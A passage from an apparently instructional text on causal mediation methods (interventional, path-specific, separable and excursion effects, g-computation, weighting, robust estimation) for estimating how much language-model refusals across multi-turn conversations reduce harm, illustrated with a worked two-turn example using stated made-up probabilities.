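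Cross-world independence can fail even when the other assumptions hold. Robins and colleagues imagine a randomised trial of ivermectin, a drug for river blindness, alongside a study of people who aren't in the trial. In the trial, participants are randomly assigned to take the drug or not, and they have access to a clinic that treats one of its side effects in the eye. Outside the trial, people choose whether to take the drug, and there is no clinic. The "treatment" is being in the trial, and the mediator is taking the drug.

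Some people are more inclined to accept medical care. This inclination doesn't confound the trial, which assigns the drug at random, or the outside study, where it affects eyesight only through use of the drug. However, the people who would choose the drug outside the trial are also the ones who would use the clinic inside it. Their mediator value in one world therefore predicts their outcome in the other, and the mediation formula can give the wrong direct effect with no sign of the error in the data.

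The same thing would happen if the untreated model's refusals depended on a feature of the request, such as blunt wording, that affected harm only through the treated model's answers. The analyst can often deal with this by recording the feature in C when there is a single request, but not when measurements are repeated.

### What a second measurement changes

In a two-turn conversation, the model refuses or answers the opening request (M₁), the user writes a second message (L), and the model refuses or answers that (M₂). The mediator is now the pair of decisions (M₁, M₂), and Y is the harm by the end of the conversation.

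L is the treatment-induced confounder introduced earlier. Users will send different messages to a version that refuses politely and suggests an alternative than to one that refuses flatly, and those messages affect both the next decision and the harm an answer could do.

To calculate the natural effects, we need the average of Y(1, M(0)), the harm in a treated conversation whose refusals follow the untreated pattern. Suppose for simplicity that both versions of the model refuse the opening request, but in different words. In the treated conversation, the user replies with L(1), and the harm from any answer depends on that message. But we have to copy the model's second decision from the untreated conversation, where the same user would have written L(0) and the model would have based its decision on that message. The average harm therefore depends on the joint distribution of L(1) and L(0).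 Each person talks to only one version, so we can estimate how often each message occurs under each version, but we never observe both messages from the same person.

Neither recording L nor running more experiments makes the natural effects identifiable. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) proved this in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* by constructing two populations that give identical results in every possible experiment but differ in how the two potential values are jointly distributed. We can recast their construction using three equally common kinds of user, who respond to a refusal by either repeating the request or adding technical detail.

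| Kind of user | Population 1: after the untreated refusal → after the treated refusal | Population 2: after the untreated refusal → after the treated refusal |
|---|---|---|
| First third | repeats → adds detail | adds detail → adds detail |
| Second third | adds detail → repeats | adds detail → repeats |
| Final third | adds detail → repeats | repeats → repeats |

In both populations, two-thirds of users add detail after the untreated refusal and one-third after the treated one. Suppose both versions answer detailed requests, because these look professional, and refuse repeated ones. Suppose also that an answer does harm only when the request was detailed. Harm occurs in 67% of untreated conversations and 33% of treated ones, so the total effect is −33 points.

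With treated messages and untreated decisions, harm occurs only if the user would add detail under both versions. Population 1 has no such users, so the natural direct effect is −67 points and the natural indirect effect is +33. In population 2 they are a third of all users, so the direct effect is −33 and the indirect effect is zero. The same data are therefore compatible with refusals having greatly increased harm and with their having made no difference.

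Avin and colleagues call a variable like L a recanting witness, because it behaves as if treated along one causal path and as if untreated along another. They also proved that, if no hidden variable affects more than one measured variable, experiments can identify the effect along a chosen set of paths exactly when there is no recanting witness.

If the treatment affected the user's second message only through the recorded refusal at turn 1, holding that refusal fixed would make the message the same with or without treatment, and the natural effects of the whole sequence of refusals would still be identifiable. But users react to the whole reply, and the refusal label records very little of it. Recording everything the user saw would solve the problem, but the mediator would then be the entire reply instead of the refusal.

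For an analyst who wants the effect through the second refusal alone, the first refusal is also a treatment-induced confounder. The same structure appears at other time scales, where L can be general capability between two checkpoints or the mix of people using a product between two months.

### When natural effects survive

If there is no treatment-induced confounder, the natural effects remain identifiable however many times we measure the mediator. VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2014), in *Mediation Analysis with Time-Varying Exposures and Mediators*, give a longitudinal version of Pearl's formula for this case. For a treatment assigned once, and within each level of C, it is

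E[Y(a, M(a′))] = Σ_m E[Y | a, m] Π_t P(m_t | a′, m₁, …, m_{t−1}),

where m is a whole sequence of refusals and answers. The product is the probability that version a′ produces that sequence. Cross-world independence is still necessary.

This exception covers few real conversations. A fixed script of user messages would remove the user's reactions, but the model's earlier replies would stay in the transcript, where they can influence later decisions and add to the harm. Putting each prompt in a fresh chat would remove that influence too, but the prompts would no longer form a conversation.

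Miles describes another exception, in which the confounder and the mediator don't interact on average in their effect on the outcome. Refusals are unlikely to meet this condition, because the harm a refusal prevents is the harm an answer would have done, which depends heavily on what the user asked for.

Outside these cases, an analyst can bound the natural effects, though the bounds may be wide, or estimate a different effect. The alternative effects differ mainly in how they treat the user's changed message.

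### Interventional effects

An interventional effect avoids the missing pair by no longer asking which refusals a particular user would have met under the other version. Let G(a) be a sequence of decisions drawn at random from those that version a produces among units with the same C. The interventional indirect effect is

E[Y(1, G(1))] − E[Y(1, G(0))],

and the interventional direct effect is

E[Y(1, G(0))] − E[Y(0, G(0))].

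VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen showed how to calculate these averages with what they call the mediational g-formula. For the two-turn conversation, within a level of C, it is

E[Y(a, G(a′))] = Σ_{m₁,m₂} { Σ_l E[Y | a, m₁, l, m₂] P(l | a, m₁) } × { Σ_{l′} P(m₁ | a′) P(l′ | a′, m₁) P(m₂ | a′, m₁, l′) }.

The left bracket is the average harm if every conversation with version a contained the decisions m₁ and m₂. The right bracket is how often version a′ produces those decisions. Each bracket sums over the user's message separately, so we don't need to know how the messages one person would send under the two versions are related.

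This approach also needs fewer assumptions. It doesn't require cross-world independence, only positivity, consistency and sequential ignorability. Sequential ignorability means that the treatment and then each refusal are as good as random given everything recorded before them. If the experimenter randomises the treatment, the doubtful assumption is that the record contains everything that affects both a refusal and the eventual harm.

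Interventional effects measure how harm would change under a policy that gave the treated version's refusals the same distribution as the untreated version's but assigned them to conversations at random. Random assignment can itself change the amount of harm. In the example with three kinds of user, the treated version answers only the detailed second messages, which are a third of the total, and harm occurs in 33% of conversations. If we assign the same share of answers at random, only a third of them go to users who wrote a detailed request, and harm falls to 11%. The interventional direct and indirect effects add up to the difference in harm between two versions randomized in this way. This difference needn't equal the total effect, though it does in this example.

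Whether that is a defect depends on the purpose. VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen argue that the interventional effect is sometimes the one we want, and give racial disparities in health as an example. We can sensibly ask how much of the disparity would remain if the two groups had the same distribution of socioeconomic status, whereas it is odd to ask what a Black person's socioeconomic status would have been had they been white. A refusal rate also describes a distribution, so a developer who scores an intervention on the rate alone leaves out which conversations the refusals occurred in, as the interventional effect does. Nabi and Benkeser object that doctors would rarely assign mediator values at random, but a software developer could easily do so.

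Estimation is harder than it looks from the definition. *Efficient and flexible causal mediation with time-varying mediators, treatments, and confounders* (Díaz, Williams and Rudolph, 2022) develops a method that allows confounders both before and after each mediator measurement and uses machine learning for the regressions. The method works only for mediators with a limited number of categories, and the computation grows with that number. Even a mediator with two categories, such as refusing or not, has 1,024 possible sequences over ten turns.

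Conversations of different lengths cause another problem. Zheng and van der Laan (2017), in *Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Time-varying Mediators and Exposures*, note that in a survival study, a living patient might draw the mediator value of someone who has died. Likewise, a user still typing at turn 5 might draw the refusal sequence of a conversation that ended at turn 2.

### Miles's objection

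Miles argues that a measure of an indirect effect should be zero when no individual has an indirect effect. He calls this the sharp null criterion. Natural indirect effects meet it, but interventional indirect effects do not without stronger assumptions than those needed to estimate them.

Miles's counterexample involves two groups. In one, the treatment changes the mediator, but the mediator doesn't affect the outcome. In the other, the mediator affects the outcome, but the treatment doesn't change it. Suppose half of a model's users can easily find the same information elsewhere, so refusing them prevents nothing, and training raises their refusal rate from 0% to 100%. The other half depend on the model, which answers all their requests both before and after training. Refusals therefore prevent no harm. But if we draw refusals at random from the whole population, the dependent users face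 a refusal rate of 50% with the treated version's draws and 0% with the untreated version's. If each answer to them does one unit of harm, the interventional indirect effect is −25 points. Miles shows that the counterexample can come arbitrarily close to 25 points in either direction.

An analyst who knew each user's group at the start could draw refusals separately within each group and would correctly get zero. In the counterexample, the analyst can learn about the groups only through a variable the treatment has already changed, and drawing refusals within levels of that variable doesn't fix the problem.

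VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen anticipated such a case and considered it "extremely pathological", since it requires no overlap at all between the units whose mediator changes and the units whose outcome the mediator affects. The course chapter *Time-varying treatments, mediators, and covariates* also doubts that it is a big worry in practice. Miles replies that with some overlap, a non-zero interventional effect is evidence of mediation but may still have the wrong sign. For the three kinds of user, for example, the interventional indirect effect is −11 points in both populations, but the natural indirect effect in population 1 is +33.

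The pathological case is plausible for refusals. On the protein-design prompts described earlier, refusals of harmless requests rose sharply from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7, while both models refused all of the riskiest ones. An analysis that drew refusals without regard to risk would count that rise as preventing harm. In a single-turn test, including the prompt's riskiness in C easily fixes this. The objection is more serious later in a conversation, because the risk then depends on messages that the treatment has already influenced.

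### Path-specific effects

Another approach still defines the indirect effect by causal routes but excludes the route that causes the trouble. *Longitudinal Mediation Analysis Using Natural Effect Models* (Mittinty and Vansteelandt, 2019) uses it for a treatment given once and a mediator measured repeatedly. The indirect effect includes only the routes on which the treatment directly changes one of the mediator measurements, which may then affect harm in any way. All other routes count as direct, including the troublesome one, which runs from the treatment to the user's message, then to the next refusal, and then to harm.

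For two turns, within a level of C, the average that we need is

Σ_{m₁,l,m₂} E[Y | a, m₁, l, m₂] P(m₁ | a′) P(l | a, m₁) P(m₂ | a′, m₁, l).

There is now only one message, l, which the user writes in response to version a. Version a′ then decides whether to refuse it. In the example with three kinds of user, the two versions follow the same rule for refusing, so the path-specific indirect effect is zero and the entire 33-point fall is direct. That seems right, because the training changed how users reacted but not the model's criteria for refusing.

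In Zheng and van der Laan's example, a diabetes programme teaches patients about the disease and makes appointments for nutrition counselling easier to get. Both changes may increase attendance at counselling. The indirect effect captures the extra attendance due to easier appointments, whereas the extra demand from better-informed patients counts towards the direct effect.

These effects sum to the total effect. Mittinty and Vansteelandt define them using each unit's own potential values, and this definition requires the usual no-confounding assumptions and a form of cross-world independence. Zheng and van der Laan get the same kind of split without the cross-world assumption by drawing each mediator value at random from its distribution under the other treatment, given the unit's own history. Conditioning on that history also prevents a continuing conversation from being assigned a decision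 from one that has ended.

Mittinty and Vansteelandt estimate the effects by weighting. Each treated conversation gets a weight equal to the product, over turns, of

P(M_t | untreated, history) / P(M_t | treated, history),

so that conversations count for more if the untreated version would have been likely to make the same decisions. In their application, on mothers' psychological distress and children's mental health, these probabilities have to come from a statistical model. With language models, an experimenter can run the untreated version on the same transcript several times and count the refusals.

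The experimenter could build the hybrid system from the one-turn example, in which the untreated version determines whether to refuse at each turn and the treated version writes the replies. Over several turns, this hybrid measures the path-specific effect rather than the natural one, because the untreated version receives messages that users wrote to the treated version.

*Inference for Causal Path-Specific Effects in Longitudinal Studies with Repeated Treatments* (Ou, He and Nabi, 2026) extends the approach to repeated treatments, with different variables measured after each one. It also provides a sensitivity analysis that shows how the estimate changes as the analyst assumes larger violations of cross-world independence.

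### Separable effects

Pearl's drug manufacturer wanted to know what would happen if the drug no longer caused headaches. One could take the question literally, make that version of the drug, and test it in a trial. In 2010, Robins and Richardson developed this idea into what are now called separable effects. Robins and colleagues later extended it to path-specific effects.

Suppose the treatment has two parts. One part, A_M, affects harm only by changing refusals, and the other, A_Y, affects harm only in other ways. Writing Y(a_M, a_Y) for the harm under each combination, the separable direct effect is

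E[Y(0, 1)] − E[Y(0, 0)],

and the separable indirect effect is

E[Y(1, 1)] − E[Y(0, 1)].

Separable effects sum to the total effect, and they don't require us to imagine forcing a refusal or to make assumptions about two worlds at once. A safety release might combine a new external filter, which blocks requests, with new training that makes the model's answers less detailed. The developer could randomly assign users to the old system, the full release or the new training alone, and compare average harm.

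Parts that behave as required are hard to find. Nabi and Benkeser note that dividing a treatment this way is more credible for some treatments, such as vaccines with distinct components, than for others. A single round of fine-tuning may have no separate part that changes only refusals. If the developer has tested only the full release and the old system, estimating the effect of one part requires further assumptions about which variables each part influences.

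Repeated turns also weaken the interpretation. Less detailed answers change what users ask next, and therefore what the filter blocks later, so the training (A_Y) also affects refusals. The trial still correctly shows how each part of the release affects harm, but the effect of the training may now include some effects that pass through refusals.

### Excursion effects for dense measurement

With hundreds of measurements per unit, there are too many possible sequences for interventional or path-specific methods to work. In *Dynamic Causal Mediation Analysis for Intensive Longitudinal Data*, Qian (2025) instead considers the effect of an excursion, which departs from the existing treatment policy at a single time t and follows it at all other times. Qian splits this effect into the part that goes through the next mediator measurement and the part that doesn't.

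Let H_t be everything recorded before the treatment at time t. For an excursion to treatment a, with the immediate mediator taking the value it would have had under b, the average outcome is

E[ E{ E(Y | H_t, A_t = a, M_t) | H_t, A_t = b } ].

This is Pearl's mediation formula with the unit's history in place of the baseline variables. The natural indirect excursion effect is the average with a = b = 1 minus the average with a = 1 and b = 0. The direct effect is the average with a = 1 and b = 0 minus the average with a = b = 0. The two effects sum to the total effect of the excursion.

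Qian's main example is HeartSteps, a 42-day trial of a phone app that was randomized five times a day to suggest physical activity or not. The mediator was the number of steps in the 30 minutes after each randomization, and the outcome was long-term activity. The indirect effect through those steps grew in relative importance as the trial went on.

The method still relies on cross-world independence, but only for the immediate mediator. Given the history so far, the mediator's value under one excursion must be independent of the outcome under the other. Later confounders don't cause a problem because Qian counts all effects that run through later mediators as direct. The assumption becomes doubtful if there is a long delay between treatment and mediator, because other consequences of the treatment can occur in between.

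A developer could imitate HeartSteps by sending each turn of a long conversation at random to the treated or the untreated version of the model. The user can't react between the choice of version and the refusal, which removes one important confounder. This would estimate the effect of a single treated turn in a conversation that otherwise mixes the two versions. It wouldn't estimate the effect of replacing the model throughout, and the method can't be used for a safety recipe that an experimenter can assign only once per training run.

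### Choosing among them

What to estimate depends first on whether the treatment can change anything, apart from the recorded refusals, that affects both later refusals and harm. If it can't, analysts can estimate the natural effects with the longitudinal formula. In most conversations, training runs and deployments it can, and the choice then depends on the decision the analysis is meant to inform.

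- If the developer could release the parts of the intervention separately, run a trial of the parts and report separable effects.
- If the experimenter can switch the treatment on and off many times within a unit, and the question is what one exposure does, use excursion effects.
- If each unit gets the treatment once, and the question is whether the model's changed refusal decisions reduced harm, use path-specific effects.
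- If the question is what a given distribution of refusals would do to harm, whatever produced it, use interventional effects.

Most tests of a refusal score will require choosing between path-specific and interventional effects. The two differ in how they treat refusals that change only because users have started writing different messages. Path-specific effects count those changes as direct, while interventional effects include them in the refusal distribution. Given Miles's objection, a claim that refusals prevented harm should rest on the path-specific effect. The interventional effect is also worth reporting when the developer's target is the refusal rate itself.

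## A two-turn example worked from start to finish

Suppose a developer randomly assigns each conversation, with equal probability, to the treated or untreated version of a model. Each conversation has the same two turns as before. The user makes a harmful request, and the model refuses (M₁ = 1) or answers (M₁ = 0). The user then rewords the request (L = 1) or repeats it (L = 0), and the model again refuses (M₂ = 1) or answers (M₂ = 0). The probabilities are made up.

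| Probability that | Untreated | Treated |
|---|---|---|
| the model refuses the opening request | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| the user rewords after an answer | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| the user rewords after a refusal | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| the model refuses a repeated request | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| the model refuses a reworded request | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Harm depends only on the second exchange, which keeps the arithmetic short. Under both versions, it is 0.05 after a refusal, 0.20 after an answer to a repeated request and 0.60 after an answer to a reworded one. The treated version refuses more at both turns, but its refusals also lead more users to reword, perhaps because the refusals explain what was wrong with the request.

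### The total effect

With the untreated version, average harm is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.125 after a repeated request and 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.435 after a reworded one. With the treated version, the corresponding averages are 0.065 and 0.325.

Untreated users reword in 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 30% of conversations, and treated users in 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 52%. Average harm is therefore 0.70 × 0.125 + 0.30 × 0.435 = 0.218 without the treatment and 0.48 × 0.065 + 0.52 × 0.325 = 0.200 with it.

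The total effect is −1.8 points. The treated version does much less harm with either kind of message, but its users send the dangerous kind more often. A refusal score would not show this, because the refusal rate over both turns rises from 47% to 75%.

Four analyses of these same conversations split the effect very differently:

| Analysis | Through refusals | Not through refusals | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
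| Path-specific | −4.9 | +3.1 | −1.8 |
| Interventional | −6.1 | +2.3 | −3.8 |
| Both refusals, ignoring the user's message | −9.6 | +7.8 | −1.8 |
| Second refusal only | −12.3 | +10.5 | −1.8 |

### The path-specific split

The path-specific effects require the average harm when the untreated version decides whether to refuse and the treated version writes the replies. Users then meet a refusal half the time and react to it as users of the treated version do, so they reword in 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 40% of conversations. The untreated version also decides whether to refuse the messages that follow, and average harm is 0.6 × 0.125 + 0.4 × 0.435 = 0.249.

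The direct effect is +3.1 points, an increase from 0.218 to 0.249. Ten more users per hundred reword their request because of how the treated version refuses, and each adds 0.31 to the harm.

The indirect effect, from 0.249 to 0.200, is −4.9 points and combines two opposing changes. Stricter decisions at the second turn lower harm to 0.6 × 0.065 + 0.4 × 0.325 = 0.169, a fall of 8.0 points. The extra refusals at the first turn then raise rewording from 40% to 52%, which adds 3.1 points. (This figure matches the direct effect by coincidence.) Rewording caused by more frequent refusals therefore counts as part of the indirect effect, and the direct effect includes only rewording caused by the way the treated version refuses.

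The other order of decomposition combines the treated version's decisions with users' reactions to the untreated version. Users reword 36% of the time, so harm is 0.64 × 0.065 + 0.36 × 0.325 = 0.159. The change in decisions then contributes −5.9 points and the change in users' reactions contributes +4.2. This order is useful to the developer because it shows that harm would fall by a further 4.2 points if the treated version could keep its decisions but refuse in a way that provoked no extra rewording.

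### The interventional split

The interventional effects replace each conversation's own refusals with a random draw from one version's sequences. Calculating these effects requires the frequency of each sequence and the average harm if every conversation had that sequence.

| First turn, second turn | Frequency, untreated | Frequency, treated | Harm if users react as untreated | Harm if users react as treated |
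|---|---|---|---|---|
| answer, answer | 0.270 | 0.036 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| answer, refusal | 0.230 | 0.164 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| refusal, answer | 0.290 | 0.272 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| refusal, refusal | 0.210 | 0.528 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

For example, the 0.290 is 0.5 × (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.7). The 0.44 is 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.60, because 60% of treated users reword after a refusal.

Multiplying each entry in a frequency column by the matching entry in a harm column and adding the products gives 0.202 when refusals and users are both untreated, 0.225 when only users are treated, and 0.164 when both are treated. The direct effect is 0.225 − 0.202, or +2.3 points, and the indirect effect is 0.164 − 0.225, or −6.1 points.

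These add up to −3.8 instead of −1.8 because 0.202 and 0.164 are the harm under random draws, not in real conversations. Both versions refuse reworded requests less often than repeated ones, so they disproportionately answer the requests that do the most harm. Random draws remove this association, which lowers harm by 1.6 points for the untreated version and by 3.6 for the treated version, whose refusal rates for the two kinds of message differ more. The 2.0-point discrepancy is the difference between those two reductions.

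The interventional direct effect is smaller than the path-specific one for a related reason. The untreated version refuses 30% of reworded requests and 50% of repeated ones, so it answers more often when more users reword. The path-specific direct effect includes those extra answers, but the interventional one leaves them out because it holds the frequency of each refusal sequence fixed.

### Ignoring the user's message

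An analyst who kept only the refusal labels might apply the longitudinal version of Pearl's formula to M₁ and M₂. This formula weights the harm under treatment for each sequence of labels by how often that sequence occurs without treatment.

In treated conversations with a refusal followed by an answer, 88% of the answers were to reworded requests, because the treated version refuses nine in ten repeated requests. The average harm in these conversations is 0.553, compared with 0.422 after two answers. The formula gives 0.27 × 0.422 + 0.29 × 0.553 + 0.44 × 0.05 = 0.296, so the direct effect is +7.8 points and the indirect effect is −9.6 points.

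The untreated version answers half of all repeated requests, and those answers do little harm. If the treated version made the same decisions about when to refuse, 68% of its answers after a refusal would go to reworded requests and the average harm would be 0.471. The analysis mistakenly uses 0.553 for this average. This makes the treated version's answers look more dangerous, although in this example an answer to a given message does the same harm under both versions.

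The two wrong effects still sum to exactly −1.8, so checking them against the total effect wouldn't expose the problem.

Reducing the refusals to one number makes things worse. Using only the second refusal gives −12.3 and +10.5. *Mediation analysis of time‐to‐event endpoints accounting for repeatedly measured mediators* (Vansteelandt, Linder and colleagues, 2019) warns against such summaries and shows how much they can disagree. In a trial of the diabetes drug liraglutide, the change in blood sugar after six months appeared to account for 40% of the drug's effect on heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths, while the latest reading at each point accounted for 8%. Vansteelandt and colleagues expect a single summary to understate the indirect effect, but here it overstates it, partly because it leaves out the first-turn refusals, which add to harm.

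### G-computation

With real data, the analyst has to estimate these probabilities, and L may be a whole message instead of a yes-or-no label. G-computation repeats the calculations above with fitted models in place of the known probabilities. It can use simulation or a chain of regressions.

The simulation needs a model for each variable at each turn, given what came before. *Livestock, pathogens, vectors, and their environment*, a study of sleeping sickness, takes this approach, fitting a separate regression for every confounder, mediator and outcome in each year. For the path-specific average, the analyst draws a first decision from the untreated model, a user's message from the treated model given that decision, and a second decision from the untreated model given both. The analyst then predicts the harm with the treated outcome model. The average predicted harm approaches 0.249 over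 many simulated conversations.

Modelling what a user will write is the hard part. The method of Vansteelandt and colleagues avoids it by working backwards with regressions that alternate between the arms. In the example:

1. Among treated conversations, regress harm on M₁, L and M₂. The predictions are 0.05, 0.20 and 0.60. Calculate one for every conversation in both arms.
2. Among untreated conversations, regress those predictions on M₁ and L. This averages over the untreated version's second decision and gives 0.125 for repeated requests and 0.435 for reworded ones.
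3. Among treated conversations, regress the new predictions on M₁. This averages over how treated users react and gives 0.187 after an answer and 0.311 after a refusal.
4. Average these over the untreated version's first decisions: 0.5 × 0.187 + 0.5 × 0.311 = 0.249.

Longer conversations need more rounds of steps 2 and 3. Every regression has to be right, because each one is fitted to the previous one's predictions. Mittinty and Vansteelandt caution that g-computation can be very sensitive to a wrong model. It also extrapolates without warning, so if the treated version never answered repeated requests, step 1 would still predict the harm of such answers from the rest of the data.

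### Weighting with a natural effect model

Weighting, as in the previous section, needs no model of users' messages. A natural effect model then summarises the reweighted averages in one regression:

E[Y(a, M(a*))] = β₀ + β₁a + β₂a* + β₃a·a*,

where a is the treatment that governs the replies and a* the treatment that governs the refusals. In the order used for the main results, the direct effect is β₁ and the indirect effect is β₂ + β₃. Mittinty and Vansteelandt's procedure, for an outcome measured once at the end, has five steps:

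1. Model the probability of treatment given baseline variables. In a randomised experiment, the developer already knows it.
2. For each turn, model the probability of a refusal given the treatment, the earlier refusals and the messages so far.
3. Enter each conversation twice, once with a* equal to its actual treatment and once with a* equal to the other one.
4. Weight each copy by the inverse of the probability of its actual treatment, multiplied by

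 w = Π_t P(M_t | a*, history) / P(M_t | a, history).

This product equals 1 in the copy where a* is the actual treatment.
5. Regress harm on a, a* and their product, using the weights.

A treated conversation that opens with an answer has a ratio of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and one that opens with a refusal has a ratio of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. At the second turn, the ratio for an answer is 0.5/0.1 = 5 if the request was repeated and 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 if it was reworded. The ratio for a refusal is 0.56 if the request was repeated and 0.60 if it was reworded. A treated conversation where the model answered both the opening request and a repeated one has a weight of 2.5 × 5 = 12.5. The weighted average of harm over treated conversations is 0.249, as before, and the coefficients are 0.218, 0.031, −0.059 and 0.011.

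The refusal models must be correct for both versions at every turn, and the final regression must be correct too. Leaving out the product term here would force the two orders of decomposition to agree when they actually differ. Harm needs no separate model. This suits language models, since a developer can rerun the model on a transcript but can't rerun the user.

If the mediator is continuous, such as the share of an answer that the model withholds, the ratio involves probability densities and becomes unstable. Ou and colleagues use Bayes' rule to replace it with a ratio of treatment probabilities. Estimating these only requires predicting which version produced a conversation. Of the conversations that open with an answer, 71.4% are untreated and 28.6% are treated, and 71.4/28.6 is again 2.5. At later turns, the analyst divides the odds that the conversation is untreated after seeing the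 decision by the same odds just before it.

The usual standard errors ignore the uncertainty in the estimated weights. Resampling whole conversations can account for it, but some resamples may contain no examples of a rare decision. Mittinty and Vansteelandt instead add random noise to the fitted treatment and mediator models, in line with their estimated uncertainty, then recompute the weights and refit the final regression. They repeat this, say, 1,000 times and combine the variation between fits with the variation within each.

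### Multiply robust estimation

G-computation depends on correct regressions and weighting on correct probabilities. *Efficient and flexible mediation analysis with time-varying mediators, treatments, and confounders* (Díaz, Williams and Rudolph, 2023; preprint 2022) combines the two methods so that, at each time point, one can make up for errors in the other. Its estimator targets the interventional effects, so it estimates the frequencies and harms in the table of refusal sequences above and sums their products.

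The correction is easiest to see with a bad regression. Take the treated harm after a refusal followed by an answer, which should be 0.44, and suppose the regression predicts 0.40 for every answer, whatever the user wrote. The estimator adds the average prediction error, with each conversation weighted by the inverse of the probability of its decisions. Such conversations make up 3.2% of the treated arm with a repeated request, a weight of 1/(0.8 × 0.1) = 12.5 and an error of −0.20. Another 24% have a reworded request, a weight of 1/(0.8 × 0.5) = 2.5 and an error of +0.20. The correction is

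0.032 × 12.5 × (−0.20) + 0.24 × 2.5 × 0.20 = +0.04,

which restores 0.44. If the regressions had been right and the weights wrong, the errors would have averaged zero and the correction would have done nothing.

At every time point, the estimator needs one correct model from each of three pairs:

- the probability of the treatment that governs the replies, or the regression that averages over what follows it
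- the probability of the mediator, or the regression of later harm on the mediator and history
- the probability of the treatment that governs the refusals, or the regression for the frequency of refusal sequences

Randomising the treatment satisfies the requirement for the first and third pairs. At each turn, either the refusal probabilities or the harm regression must still be correct, but which one is correct can differ between turns.

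This structure also lets the analyst use machine learning. The errors of flexible methods shrink more slowly than the usual 1/√n rate of sampling error, but the estimator's leading error is a product of two models' errors. If each model's error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4), the product shrinks faster than 1/√n, and ordinary confidence intervals become valid in large samples. The analyst fits each model on one part of the data and predicts for the rest, so that no model is used on conversations it may have overfit. All of one user's conversations should stay in the same part.

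Díaz and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 simulated datasets at each of three sample sizes. With a deliberately wrong outcome regression, the bias stayed at or below 0.005, although they warn against expecting good intervals from wrong models in general. The intervals for the indirect effect were too wide, covering the true effect in 98% to 100% of datasets instead of 95%.

Ou and colleagues provide similar estimators for path-specific effects. For the split in the example, their density-based version requires two of three groups of models to be correct: the treatment probabilities, the refusal models, and the models for users' messages and harm together. Their regression-based version doesn't require modelling the distribution of messages, so it is more practical for text. In their simulations, models that left out important interactions had a bias of about −0.03 that did not shrink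 with more data. Coverage of the nominal 95% intervals fell from about 96% with 500 units to 88% with 8,000, because the intervals narrowed around the wrong value. A combination of machine-learning methods reached 94% coverage.

None of this helps when a variable is missing from the data. If the data omitted the user's message, even Díaz and colleagues' estimator would converge to −9.6 and +7.8.

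### Extreme weights and poor overlap

Large weights show where the two versions rarely make the same decision. In the example, conversations with a weight of 12.5 make up 1.6% of the treated arm but 20% of its total weight, so a few unusual conversations can strongly affect the estimate.

The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², measures the loss. It is roughly the number of equally weighted conversations that would give the same precision. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating ICU Discharge Strategies* (2026) prefers it to the coefficient of variation of the weights because it can be read as a sample size. With the weights in the example, 1,000 treated conversations give about the same precision as 275 equally weighted ones.

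Weighting works far less well for a stricter model. If the treated version refused 99% of repeated requests instead of 90%, the largest weight would be 125, and 1,000 conversations would have an effective sample size of about 35. On average, only 1.6 conversations in 1,000 would have the largest weight, and a fifth of samples of 1,000 would contain none.

Longer conversations make the problem worse because the ratios multiply. With ten independent turns that each had the first turn's refusal probabilities, 1,000 treated conversations would have an effective sample size of about 12. *Balancing Weights for Causal Mediation Analysis* (Kawato, 2026) shows how quickly such products grow even with one mediator. If only 1% of units with certain baseline variables are untreated, and only 1% of the units that also have a certain mediator value are treated, the weight is 0.99/(0.01 × 0.01) = 9,900.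 Randomising the treatment with equal odds would reduce the weight to 198.

Another check is that the average weight within the treated arm, before multiplying by the inverse treatment probability, should be close to 1. *The roll-out of a health insurance program and its impact* cites an observation by Cole and Hernán that poor overlap tends to push weights away from 1. If the treated version refused every repeated request, the average in the example would be 0.7, because the untreated version answers repeated requests in 30% of the conversations that the weighted sample is meant to represent, and no treated conversation would match those. An average near 1 is not enough to show good overlap, though, since the weights in the 99% case also average 1 in expectation.

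Analysts often truncate large weights, which improves precision but can add bias. Capping the example's weights at their 95th percentile, 3.125, raises the effective sample size from 275 to about 570 per 1,000 but changes the split from −4.9 and +3.1 to −5.4 and +3.7. Mittinty and Vansteelandt capped their weights at 6.1 in their study of children's mental health and described the results as similar. Most of them were, but the odds ratio for the direct effect at age 3 rose from 1.27 (interval 0.90 to 1.80) to 1.59 (1.28 to 1.99). Because truncation can make an unclear effect look clear, an analyst should report results with and without it.

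It also helps to check the weights. In the example, the reweighted treated conversations should have a first-turn refusal rate of 50%, and second-turn refusal rates of 50% after repeated requests and 30% after reworded ones. Users should still reword 60% of the time after a refusal, because that is the rate among treated users.

Kawato builds this check into the method by choosing the least variable weights that make selected averages match exactly, or nearly so when that is impossible. In an experiment with 265 participants, ordinary weights left one average 0.31 standard deviations off target at the second stage, and Kawato's balancing weights removed the gap. Both methods gave similar estimates of the total and direct effects but attributed the indirect effect to different mediators.

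## Where the no-confounding assumptions fail for trained models

According to *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (2025), even interventional effects require consistency, positivity at every step and no unobserved confounding. Training a model can violate all three assumptions. Randomising the safety recipe usually makes the total effect identifiable, but it does little to help separate that effect into direct and indirect parts, because most of the violations arise after the random assignment.

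### The same weights produce the refusals and the answers

A model's weights at a checkpoint determine both how often it refuses (the mediator) and what it writes when it answers, which affects harm (the outcome). The weights depend on the treatment and the random seed. An analysis that leaves them out violates the assumption that refusals and harm have no unrecorded common cause.

The error can be large. Suppose that refusals fall on requests at random and that the untreated model refuses 70% of harmful requests. Its answers do an average harm of 0.50 and its refusals do none, so average harm is 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.15. The safety recipe has two equally common results, depending on the seed. It changes nothing in a weak run, while in a strong run the model refuses 90% of requests and its answers do an average harm of only 0.20, so average harm falls to 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.02. Average harm across treated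 runs is 0.085, and the total effect is 0.085 − 0.15 = −0.065.

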